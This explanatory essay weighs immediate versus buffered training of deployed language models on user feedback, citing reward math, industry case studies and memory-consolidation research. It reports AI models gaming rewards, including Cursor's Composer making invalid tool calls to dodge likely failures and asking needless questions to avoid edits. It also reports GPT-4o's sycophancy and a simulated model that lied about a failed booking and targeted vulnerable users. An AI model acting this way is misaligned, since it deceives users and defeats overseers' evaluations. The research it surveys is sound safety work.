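# Buffering and Consolidating Value Updates in Deployed AI Models

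## How feedback changes a deployed model, and the argument for making it wait

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chat assistant, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of a neural network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to bring the network's output closer to what its developers want. After the model is released, users react to its answers. They press a thumbs-down button, pick one of two answers, edit a draft, or complain that they asked for something else. These reactions are all preference feedback, meaning any sign of which answer a person prefers, and developers can train the model on them.

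Developers who train a deployed model on feedback can let each reaction change the weights soon after it arrives, or they can store the reactions for a while, check them, mix them with older examples and only then train. The timing matters most when feedback affects something general, such as the model's honesty, because one set of weights usually serves a great many users. This problem belongs to continual learning, the study of systems that learn from a sequence of experiences without starting from scratch.

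The running example is a chat assistant with two habits that users downvote. It refuses safe questions about medicines, such as whether an adult can take two common painkillers on the same day, and it criticises business plans frankly. The refusals are errors that the developer should correct, but the criticism is accurate even when it is unwelcome, as when a user's plan would lose money on every sale. Both complaints look the same in a log of thumbs-down clicks.

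Its medical half has a counterpart in tests of real models. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 clinical scenarios that presents matched cases to models, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation. In one case, the patient takes alprazolam, an anxiety drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, has ten days of pills left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus declined to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded answers, but gave the psychiatrist one in all five. On a scale of omission harm from 0 to 4, the five models that Gringras could compare scored on average 0.38 points worse with the patient's wording according to one AI judge, and 0.22 points worse according to another. These gaps are modest, and Gringras wrote the scenarios to set caution against usefulness, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate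 for everyday medical questions. The alprazolam case is also harder than a question about painkillers because, according to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full taper. Caution is the right response in six control scenarios, and a model simply trained not to refuse would get those wrong.

### From a reaction to a changed weight

Developers commonly use feedback to change a model through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT: the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with a set of reward signals, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward signal can score correctness, helpfulness, safety or whether users like the answer, and the balance among the signals shapes the model's behaviour. Since people cannot score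 every response, developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can serve as another signal, as they did in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which is true of the medicine refusals. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which is the problem with the business plans.

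Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model. For each pair it computes a loss, a number that training then pushes down:

loss = −log σ(r), where σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

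r = β × [ log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it probability π_ref(y|x). r measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The function σ converts r to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that a person would choose y₊. The developer sets the constant β, which serves the same purpose as the penalty in reinforcement learning. When β is small, the probabilities have to change a lot to increase r, so training moves the model further from the reference.

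Suppose a user prefers a plain answer about painkillers to a refusal. Before training, the two copies agree, so r is 0, σ(r) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Training then raises the log-probability of the plain answer by 3 and lowers that of the refusal by 7. With β at 0.1, r becomes 0.1 × (3 + 7) = 1, σ(r) is about 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's contribution to the update is scaled by σ(−r), which falls from 0.5 to about 0.27 in this example and is close to 1 for a pair whose order the model gets badly wrong.

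The loss is calculated in the same way whether the rejected answer is a refusal and the preferred one a plain answer, or the rejected answer is frank criticism and the preferred one warm praise. No term in the loss represents truth, the person's reason, or the range of topics to which the preference should apply. A thumbs-down on a single answer does not supply a pair, so the developer has to find or generate the better answer, and that choice already involves interpreting the complaint. Both sets of complaints also fit one simple rule, which is that the better answer is the one that pleases the person. A model that learned this rule would answer the medicine questions, stop criticising the plans, and perhaps also try to please people on subjects nobody had complained about.

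If a model keeps learning and the developer replaces the frozen reference with a new copy after every update, β restrains how far each update moves the model but not how far it moves in total. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote from the CoLLAS 2025 conference, makes the more general point that many existing alignment methods assume a single static base model.

### Three places where feedback can land

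Feedback can change a deployed model's responses without changing its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a deployed system learns. In-context learning uses the current conversation. For example, a founder who asks the assistant to skip the compliments gets blunter comments only until the session ends. Storage-based learning saves the request in an external store, such as a chat app's memory feature, which the system reads in later sessions while the weights stay fixed. Parameter-based learning changes the weights. If all users share those weights, responses also change for people who never gave feedback. But a store can also serve many users, and a developer can maintain separate weights for one user, so the level of learning alone does not determine how many people the feedback affects.

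The levels differ most in how easily a developer can undo a mistake. Barez (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, writes that a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, but he likens removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery and sees no reliable way to do it. He adds that nothing separates the weights behind safe behaviour from those behind skill. A developer can go back to a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, but loses anything good the model has learned since.

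Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, see the field shifting from changing parameters toward adapting the surrounding system through memory, skill libraries and similar components. Developers can therefore respond to a complaint before they use it to update the weights. For example, a stored instruction could have the assistant answering routine medicine questions the same afternoon.

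The weights of commercial models have mostly changed in discrete releases. In the usual cycle, as Barez described it in January 2026, developers freeze a model, deploy it, collect feedback, then train, evaluate and deploy a new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from continual learning because they lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. The releases are still relevant to timing, because feedback used to train a new version affects its weights, and a developer can train on that feedback immediately or after a week of checks.

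### Core dispositions and local habits

Pacchiardi and colleagues call what a system tends to do its "propensities", and their examples include refusal patterns, honesty and interaction style. A core disposition is a narrower kind of tendency, one that shows across many topics and users, such as honesty or willingness to disagree. The term excludes habits confined to one kind of task and the tastes of a single user.

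Feedback about what seems like a matter of taste, such as the length of answers, can also change a model's honesty. Suppose a founder who likes brevity submits a plan that loses two dollars on every order. The assistant can reply that each order loses two dollars and the price has to change, or that the idea is promising and the pricing deserves another look. Both replies are short, but the founder learns about the loss only from the first. The model becomes less honest if the founder's approval of short replies teaches it to leave out unwelcome information.

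Some evidence suggests that instructions about style also change content. *Phare* (2025) found that most of the models it tested produced more misinformation when told to answer concisely. AI judges assessed the answers, and a manual check of 50 verdicts with the instruction and 50 without found three errors in each group, so a bias toward long answers probably does not explain the result. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that answers kept an average of 49.8% of their factual claims under simple style constraints. When bullet points were banned, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. Both studies tested prompt instructions rather than training, so they show that changing style can change substance, but not how often feedback causes this.

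A practical way to classify such a case is to keep the request for brevity while varying the topic and the user. If the short answers still include bad news, the model has learned a style. If they leave it out, and so do answers to people who never asked for brevity, a core disposition has changed.

By this test, the assistant's frankness about business plans is part of a core disposition. The medicine refusals are harder to place because they concern one topic but may depend on a general threshold for refusing. Barez describes a hypothetical scenario in which such a threshold could erode. Users push back on refusals, most of them have legitimate reasons, and a model that learns from their satisfaction comes to refuse less often on all topics. This scenario explains why even a correct complaint can call for some care in training.

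### Writing at once and holding back

Direct writing means training feedback into the weights soon after it arrives, with little held back for review. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example. Suppose a user wants a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method gives the same model the original question together with the complaint, and computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) of the old answer would then have been. The next update lowers the probability of tokens that the complaint made less likely and raises the probability of those it made more likely. The method needs no ratings, and in the online version the update comes directly after the user's message.

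The method works quickly. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, the trained model beat its starting version in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 interactions. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style to match. Another model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. These results are evidence against the claim that immediate updates always destroy earlier learning. However, they come from simulated users with steady tastes, and a preference for casual prose is very different from a wish to hear that one's plan is good. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves warn that users may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

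The alternative begins with a buffer, which stores feedback outside the weights before it may change them. Consolidation is the later step that selects from this stored feedback and uses it to make lasting changes to the network. It often involves replay, which means training on old examples, either stored or regenerated, together with the new ones. For the chat assistant, the wait would give a pharmacist time to confirm that the refusals were needless and an accountant time to find that the criticism was sound.

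In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a small version of the full cycle, with day and night phases that resemble a theory of the brain's two learning systems. During the day, a small language model attempts 30 tasks, and a judge selects the attempts worth learning from. At night, the program trains an adapter, a small set of added weights separate from the main model, on the selected attempts and the 150 most recent training examples. Feedback waits less than a day, so preventing bad updates depends mostly on the selection, and if the selection is poor, the wait only delays the damage. One judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night of training. In a test where simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done their task, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked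 the agent.

### The four premises

The argument for buffering runs as follows.

1. Single pieces of feedback are unreliable guides to whether an answer was good.
2. Training on new feedback alone damages earlier learning.
3. Holding feedback and mixing it with older examples gives a better general disposition than training on it as it comes.
4. The delay costs less than the errors it prevents.

The following sections test each of these premises. No published experiment appears to compare immediate with buffered value updates in a live general-purpose model, so the evidence has to come from separate findings, and a result that supports one premise may have no bearing on the others. For example, a network could retain everything it had learned and still learn a false lesson from flattered founders. Every complaint about the medicine refusals could also be correct, yet hasty training on those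 complaints could still make the model less cautious where caution is right.

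## What happened when user feedback changed deployed models

Several companies have trained deployed models on their users' reactions and described the results. Their accounts offer a test of the first premise, that single pieces of feedback are unreliable. Fast updates look most promising in programming, where people can often see whether the work succeeded.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and changes code at a programmer's request. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how the company trains Composer on programmers' reactions. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from interactions with the live checkpoint. Software in the editor records how programmers respond, and Cursor turns those responses into rewards. It then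 uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights and tests the new version for significant regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests. If the results are good, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day.

This comes close to direct writing, because feedback waits only a few hours and Jackson and colleagues describe no review of individual reactions. But they call the training objective noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress. Even a developer that updates its model this often does not rely on single reactions, which supports the first premise.

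Cursor checked the result with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares what they do. For Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report baseline rates or margins of error.

Cursor updates its models quickly because training data goes stale. Reinforcement learning trains a model on samples of its own behaviour, and after an update the old samples come from a model that is no longer in use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains this for Tab, an earlier Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each Tab checkpoint and gather the data for the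 next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The company adds that, for Composer, older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. This is a drawback of buffering. If a developer holds founders' complaints for a month, some will concern a tone the assistant no longer uses. The problem is probably smaller for methods such as DPO, which can learn from stored pairs of answers.

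Both models' behaviour also depended heavily on how the developer converted user reactions into rewards. A simplified version of Tab's reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Below that, training pushes the model to suggest nothing, as Cursor intended.

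Composer's rewards accidentally included a similar zero. Composer makes tool calls to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. An invalid call therefore scored better than a real attempt at a task that Composer would probably fail. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting these calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company noticed it.

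Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed the effect on how often Composer edited code and changed the reward function. This makes the A/B figures harder to interpret. If the figure for persistent edits is a share of all edits, it can rise because Composer writes better code or because it avoids difficult changes.

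Cursor's scoring rules caused both failures, not the programmers, and holding the same data for longer would not have changed those rules. A fast feedback loop may even be an advantage here, since Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose cheats that would score well in a simulation. Their argument holds only if users can tell when a job has gone wrong. Programmers often can, because the code fails, but a founder who is told that a loss-making plan is excellent may not discover the problem for a year. Tests before release are also weaker for a model's manner than for its code. When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it wrote that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well.

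### A tested update that failed

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through more kinds of checks than Cursor describes, but it still made ChatGPT flatter its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

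OpenAI's account is similar but milder. Its offline tests generally looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the people in the A/B test had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost at once about unearned praise. When one jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored the early signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something had gone wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

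The update had combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter internal finding, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts compares HH with a version trained without the clicks, so it is unclear how much of the change the clicks caused.

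Before the update went live, OpenAI had collected the feedback in bulk, combined it with other rewards and tried the result on a small group of users. But the A/B test relied on much the same evidence as the new reward: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people like flattery, a flattering model does well on both, so waiting another month for more of this data would probably have led to the same mistake. The tone team had different evidence, because its members had talked with the model themselves and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the team's judgment. It also had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

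A longer trial might have worked, because users may tire of flattery. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve, and it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Later events give this idea only limited support. The version OpenAI restored had been live since late March and was also too flattering, but the company kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

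In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5, which validated users less, the default model, and some users felt they had lost a friend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. A system that trained directly on those complaints could have undone the correction by making the model validate users more again.

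The correction was substantial. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that, by OpenAI's own measurements, sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. After the rollback, OpenAI had also committed to blocking a launch over poor behaviour even when the A/B results look good. That commitment gives more weight to evidence other than clicks, which matters more here than extra time.

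### What a heart measures

Meta ran a cleaner experiment on its chatbot, Meta AI, with versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. They trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

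The smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. About one response in a thousand receives a heart, so a million prompts yield roughly 1,000 hearts without the new reward, 1,097 with the smaller weight and 1,280 with the larger. Even with a million prompts, the size of the smaller gain was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Despite the gains, average helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and the trained models became more likely to end conversations. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger, and both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed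 gibberish.

Han and colleagues found that the heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give any refusal a heart. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Training on hearts alone could therefore start the general erosion of refusals in Barez's scenario. The predictor was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

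Yet it predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Approval can therefore be highly consistent and still be a poor guide to truth. A developer who waited for a stable pattern in the feedback before training would find one here and train on it.

### Models that learn whom to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation that training on user feedback can teach a model to deceive users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users and was then trained on their positive or negative ratings. In one setting, it had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could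 not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

The more worrying result came from therapy-like conversations, in which most simulated users rewarded sound advice but 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as substance abuse. Each conversation included background about the user's character, and the model learned to use it to encourage harmful habits in the vulnerable 2% while advising the others properly. Its scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, and an average across all users would hardly reveal the problem either.

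Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that resemble parts of a buffer. They mixed standard safety examples into every round, making up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Before training, they also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful. Filtering often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped lying about the error and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had trouble detecting this subtler behaviour, so those examples stayed in the training data.

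These experiments used small models and simulated users that the researchers designed to be exploitable. They show what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in practice. The later experiment at Meta involved real people, and its visible side effects were much milder. However, Han and colleagues do not report testing whether the model manipulated a vulnerable minority of users, and a rise in the average rate of hearts could not rule this out.

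### Random noise, shared bias and hostile intent

A user might give a thumbs-down to a frank review of their business plan by accident, out of disappointment, or as part of an attempt to make the assistant uncritical. A buffer helps more with some of these cases than with others.

Random noise is error that has no consistent direction. People press the wrong button, or mark down a good answer because the page loaded slowly. In a large batch these errors mostly cancel out, so the developer only has to wait for enough reactions. That takes hours for Cursor, but it would take much longer for a signal as rare as Meta's hearts, or for a question that few people ask.

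When people share a bias, their feedback tends to be wrong in the same direction. If most founders dislike hearing that their plan will lose money, collecting more clicks will only measure that dislike more precisely. The extra time is useful if the developer spends it on evidence that doesn't come from the same reactions. An accountant could check the plan, or the developer could find out some months later how the business did.

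The strength of the bias depends a good deal on who gives the feedback. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. For each dataset, they calculated the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from crowdworkers; 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, an open platform where users vote on competing models' answers; and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

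Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The datasets differed most on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. People therefore don't always reward flattery, and a developer could ask a different group of raters to judge a sample of the buffered feedback before training on it. The developer would need to break down the results by topic. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

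Interpreting user reactions more carefully helps only partly. In Kongsilp's simulations of nightly training, the share of failures among the accepted lessons predicted how badly a model would end up performing, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs. A stricter judge accepted a lesson only if the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five runs with this judge stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but by day 60 their performance had declined because so few lessons passed. Careful interpretation also could not help in the test where customers thanked the agent for unfinished tasks, because the customers did not know the tasks were unfinished.

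Hostile users give false feedback on purpose to change what the model tells other people. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's ratings can alter a small model's answers for everyone. Deliberately false ratings all push the same way, so they do not cancel out as accidental ones do. A buffer gives the developer time to check whether a proposed change comes from a handful of accounts, limit how much any one account can contribute, and delete suspect ratings before they affect the weights. It offers less protection against a patient attacker with many accounts that behave like ordinary ones. The developer would then have to examine how the feedback would change the model as well as who sent it.

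## Memory consolidation in the brain and how far the comparison holds

The argument for buffering takes the words "consolidation" and "replay" from research on memory, and some of its appeal comes from the idea that brains already work this way. That research is mainly relevant to the second and third premises, that training on new feedback alone damages earlier learning and that mixing it with older examples gives a better result. It is much less relevant to whether the feedback was right.

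### A fast store and a slow learner

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals have two learning systems that work at different speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, and the regions around it can store the details of an event after one or a few exposures. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, holds general knowledge and skills, and its connections change only slightly with each experience. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates stored patterns, the activity spreads back to the neocortex, and each repetition changes the connections there a little more. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. Memory researchers call this gradual process consolidation.

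Much of the evidence comes from brain damage. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from a patient known as HM, he could not form lasting memories of new events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation but seemed to keep older ones. In experiments, rats whose hippocampus researchers damaged within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while rats that kept it for longer did much better. This suggests that the neocortex takes over memories from the hippocampus with time. If the neocortex had instead held a weak copy of everything from the start, that copy would only have faded, and animals without a hippocampus would remember recent events at least as well as older ones.

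The evidence for replay was weaker in 1995. Recordings from rats showed that hippocampal cells that had fired together while the animal explored also fired together when it slept afterwards. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) cites stronger evidence. Replay runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, so the brain can repeat one event many times in a single sleep. Disrupting the bursts of activity during which replay occurs impairs consolidation in rats, so replay seems to be one of the causes of consolidation.

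Consolidation loses some details of an event. McClelland and colleagues give the example of a person who first heard Neil Armstrong's words from the moon at a grandfather's birthday party. If the person recalls the words in many settings, the neocortex will keep what those occasions have in common, and the party may be forgotten. Feedback could lose its context in a similar way. A founder's complaint about harsh criticism makes more sense alongside the plan that would lose money, but a developer who deletes the original record after training can't recover the plan from the weights.

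### Why the slow learner has to be slow

McClelland and colleagues asked why the brain does not store new memories directly in the neocortex. Drawing on artificial neural networks, they proposed two reasons for learning slowly.

One is that each experience is only a single sample of the world. A simplified version of a learning rule they discuss is:

Δw = ε × (x − w)

Here w is a connection's current strength, x is the strength implied by the latest experience, Δw is the change in w, and ε is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. When ε is 1, each experience erases the effect of all earlier ones. When ε is small, w becomes a running average over many experiences.

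Suppose 20% of answers to a certain kind of question draw a complaint, and x is 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. Once w has settled, it typically differs from the true rate by about 23 percentage points if ε is 0.5, 9 points if ε is 0.1, and 3 points if ε is 0.01. But a smaller ε also makes w slower to adjust. If the true rate changes, w takes about 7 answers to move halfway to the new rate when ε is 0.1, and about 69 when ε is 0.01. This is a simple case of the stability–plasticity trade-off between keeping earlier learning and changing quickly in response to something new.

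Like a larger batch of clicks, this averaging removes random error but not a bias that users share.

The other reason is that the right change to one connection depends on all the others. For example, a network might output the product of two weights, both equal to 1, when the correct output is 2. Doubling either weight would fix the error, but doubling both would give 4. In a network with many layers, the right change to nearly every weight depends on other weights in this way. Training therefore has to change all of them slightly, measure the error again and recalculate the changes.

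Both reasons favour small steps, which a developer can take as soon as feedback arrives. But small steps require many repetitions and an event happens only once, so a separate store is needed. The hippocampus keeps the event available so that it can be replayed to the neocortex among other experiences. It also lets the animal act on the event immediately. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of an animal that has narrowly escaped a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place without needing further encounters to learn the danger. Similarly, a stored instruction can let a chat assistant act on feedback immediately.

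### New facts, alone and mixed with old ones

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains only on new material. McClelland and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on one list of word pairs, then on a second list that paired the same cue words with different words. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right, whereas people can still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second.

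Most knowledge is less arbitrary than word pairs, so McClelland and colleagues used a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about plants and animals. Its input is a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and its output should be every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through the whole set of facts, the network represented similar things with similar patterns of activity, so the robin's pattern was close to the canary's and far from the oak's. When they then taught the network only what a sparrow is, with the old facts mixed in, it correctly inferred the other properties that sparrows share with robins and canaries.

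The trained network then learned about penguins, which are birds but swim and cannot fly. One run repeated only the penguin facts, while the other added them to the full set of old facts. Both runs used the same learning rate.

The network learned about penguins much faster when it was trained on nothing else, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish swim, but its answers about other birds became much worse. In the mixed run, it needed more exposures to learn about penguins, but the rest of its knowledge changed only slightly.

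This result supports the second premise and part of the third. Because the step size was the same in both runs, it also separates the benefit of mixing from the benefit of learning slowly. The same overlap that had helped the network with sparrows damaged what it had learned about robins. McClelland and colleagues note that methods that reduce the overlap between patterns also reduce interference, but they remove much of the network's ability to generalise. Such methods would suit a core disposition poorly, because it has to show across many topics.

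For the chat assistant, complaints about needless refusals are like the penguin facts, because training on them alone could weaken refusals in general. If the training also included questions a careful pharmacist would decline to answer, the model might learn where the correction stops applying.

But the penguin facts and the old facts were all true. If the researchers had mixed in the false statement that penguins have gills, the network could have learned that too with little harm to its knowledge of robins. Interleaving, McClelland and colleagues' term for this mixing, protects old learning from new learning whether or not either is correct.

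### Which experiences the brain consolidates

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the hippocampus can give extra weight to experiences that are surprising, rewarding or important to the animal's goals, even if they are rare. This revises the earlier view that the neocortex slowly absorbs everything. In rats, replay favours routes that lead to rewards. Their human example is a child who has met many friendly dogs and then one aggressive dog. If the neocortex simply averaged these meetings, the aggressive dog would barely affect the child's general knowledge of dogs, but extra replay of that meeting can increase its effect.

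A developer could likewise replay rare but serious feedback more often. If one in every 1,000 stored reports describes a dangerous dose, replaying those reports 50 times as often as the others raises their share of the training from 0.1% to almost 5%. Kumaran and colleagues also warn that in post-traumatic stress disorder, repeated reactivation may turn a single terrible event into a dominant memory. A vivid complaint that went viral could dominate a training set in the same way, unless the developer limits how often training repeats any one case.

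More replay can also do harm when experience is hard to predict. Janelia's *New theory better explains how the brain stores memories* (2023) summarises a theory on this point by Weinan Sun, Madhu Advani and colleagues. They propose that a memory should move to the neocortex only if this improves generalisation, the ability to deal with new cases.

Their model consists of three simple networks:

- The teacher stands for the environment. It turns inputs into outputs by a fixed rule and adds random noise.
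- The notebook stands for the hippocampus. It records examples from the teacher, noise included, and replays them.
- The student stands for the neocortex. It trains on the replayed examples until it can predict outputs itself.

When the teacher adds no noise, each round of replay makes the student better at new cases. With a moderately noisy teacher, the student improves at first, then gets worse as it starts to learn the noise. With a very noisy teacher, any replay can make the student worse. The best policy is to stop the transfer when performance on new cases starts to fall, and leave the remaining detail in the notebook, where it can still be retrieved.

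A case with a single number shows why. Suppose the student's guess starts at 0, and it moves a fraction c of the way towards one noisy reading of the true value. If the true value has variance S around 0 and the noise has variance N, the average squared error is:

error = (1 − c)² × S + c² × N

The error is smallest when c = S / (S + N). If S is 1 and N is 2, the best c is 1/3, and a student that moves a third of the way toward the reading has an error of about 0.67. A student that learns nothing has an error of 1, and one that copies the reading in full has an error of 2.

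Some data fit the theory. In one brain-imaging study, people learned which faces belonged at which positions on a screen. Over time, the connection between the relevant brain areas grew stronger for positions that followed a hidden rule and weaker for positions that researchers had assigned at random. When Janelia described the work, researchers had not yet tested the theory directly or tested how the brain might tell predictable experience from unpredictable. A developer would also have to find a way to make that distinction.

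Applied to feedback, the theory gives a good reason to leave erratic reactions in the buffer. But approval can be highly predictable, as Meta's hearts were, so a filter that admits whatever generalises to the next reaction would also admit flattery. The developer has to choose whether the model should get better at predicting that the user will be pleased or that the plan will make money.

### Familiar material and recalled memories

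The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. Kumaran and colleagues describe experiments that Tse and colleagues published in 2007, in which rats learned where to find food in an arena. The flavour of a sample in the start box, such as banana, indicated the location. The rats needed several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and places. They then learned two new pairs from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats did not learn new pairs this quickly in an unfamiliar arena.

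Simulations with the plant and animal network gave a similar result. The network quickly learned about a new bird that could fly without damaging its other knowledge, but it still needed slow, mixed training to learn about a bird that swam and could not fly. Kumaran and colleagues therefore amended the theory to hold that learning must be slow to avoid catastrophic interference only when the new information conflicts with knowledge already stored in the neocortex.

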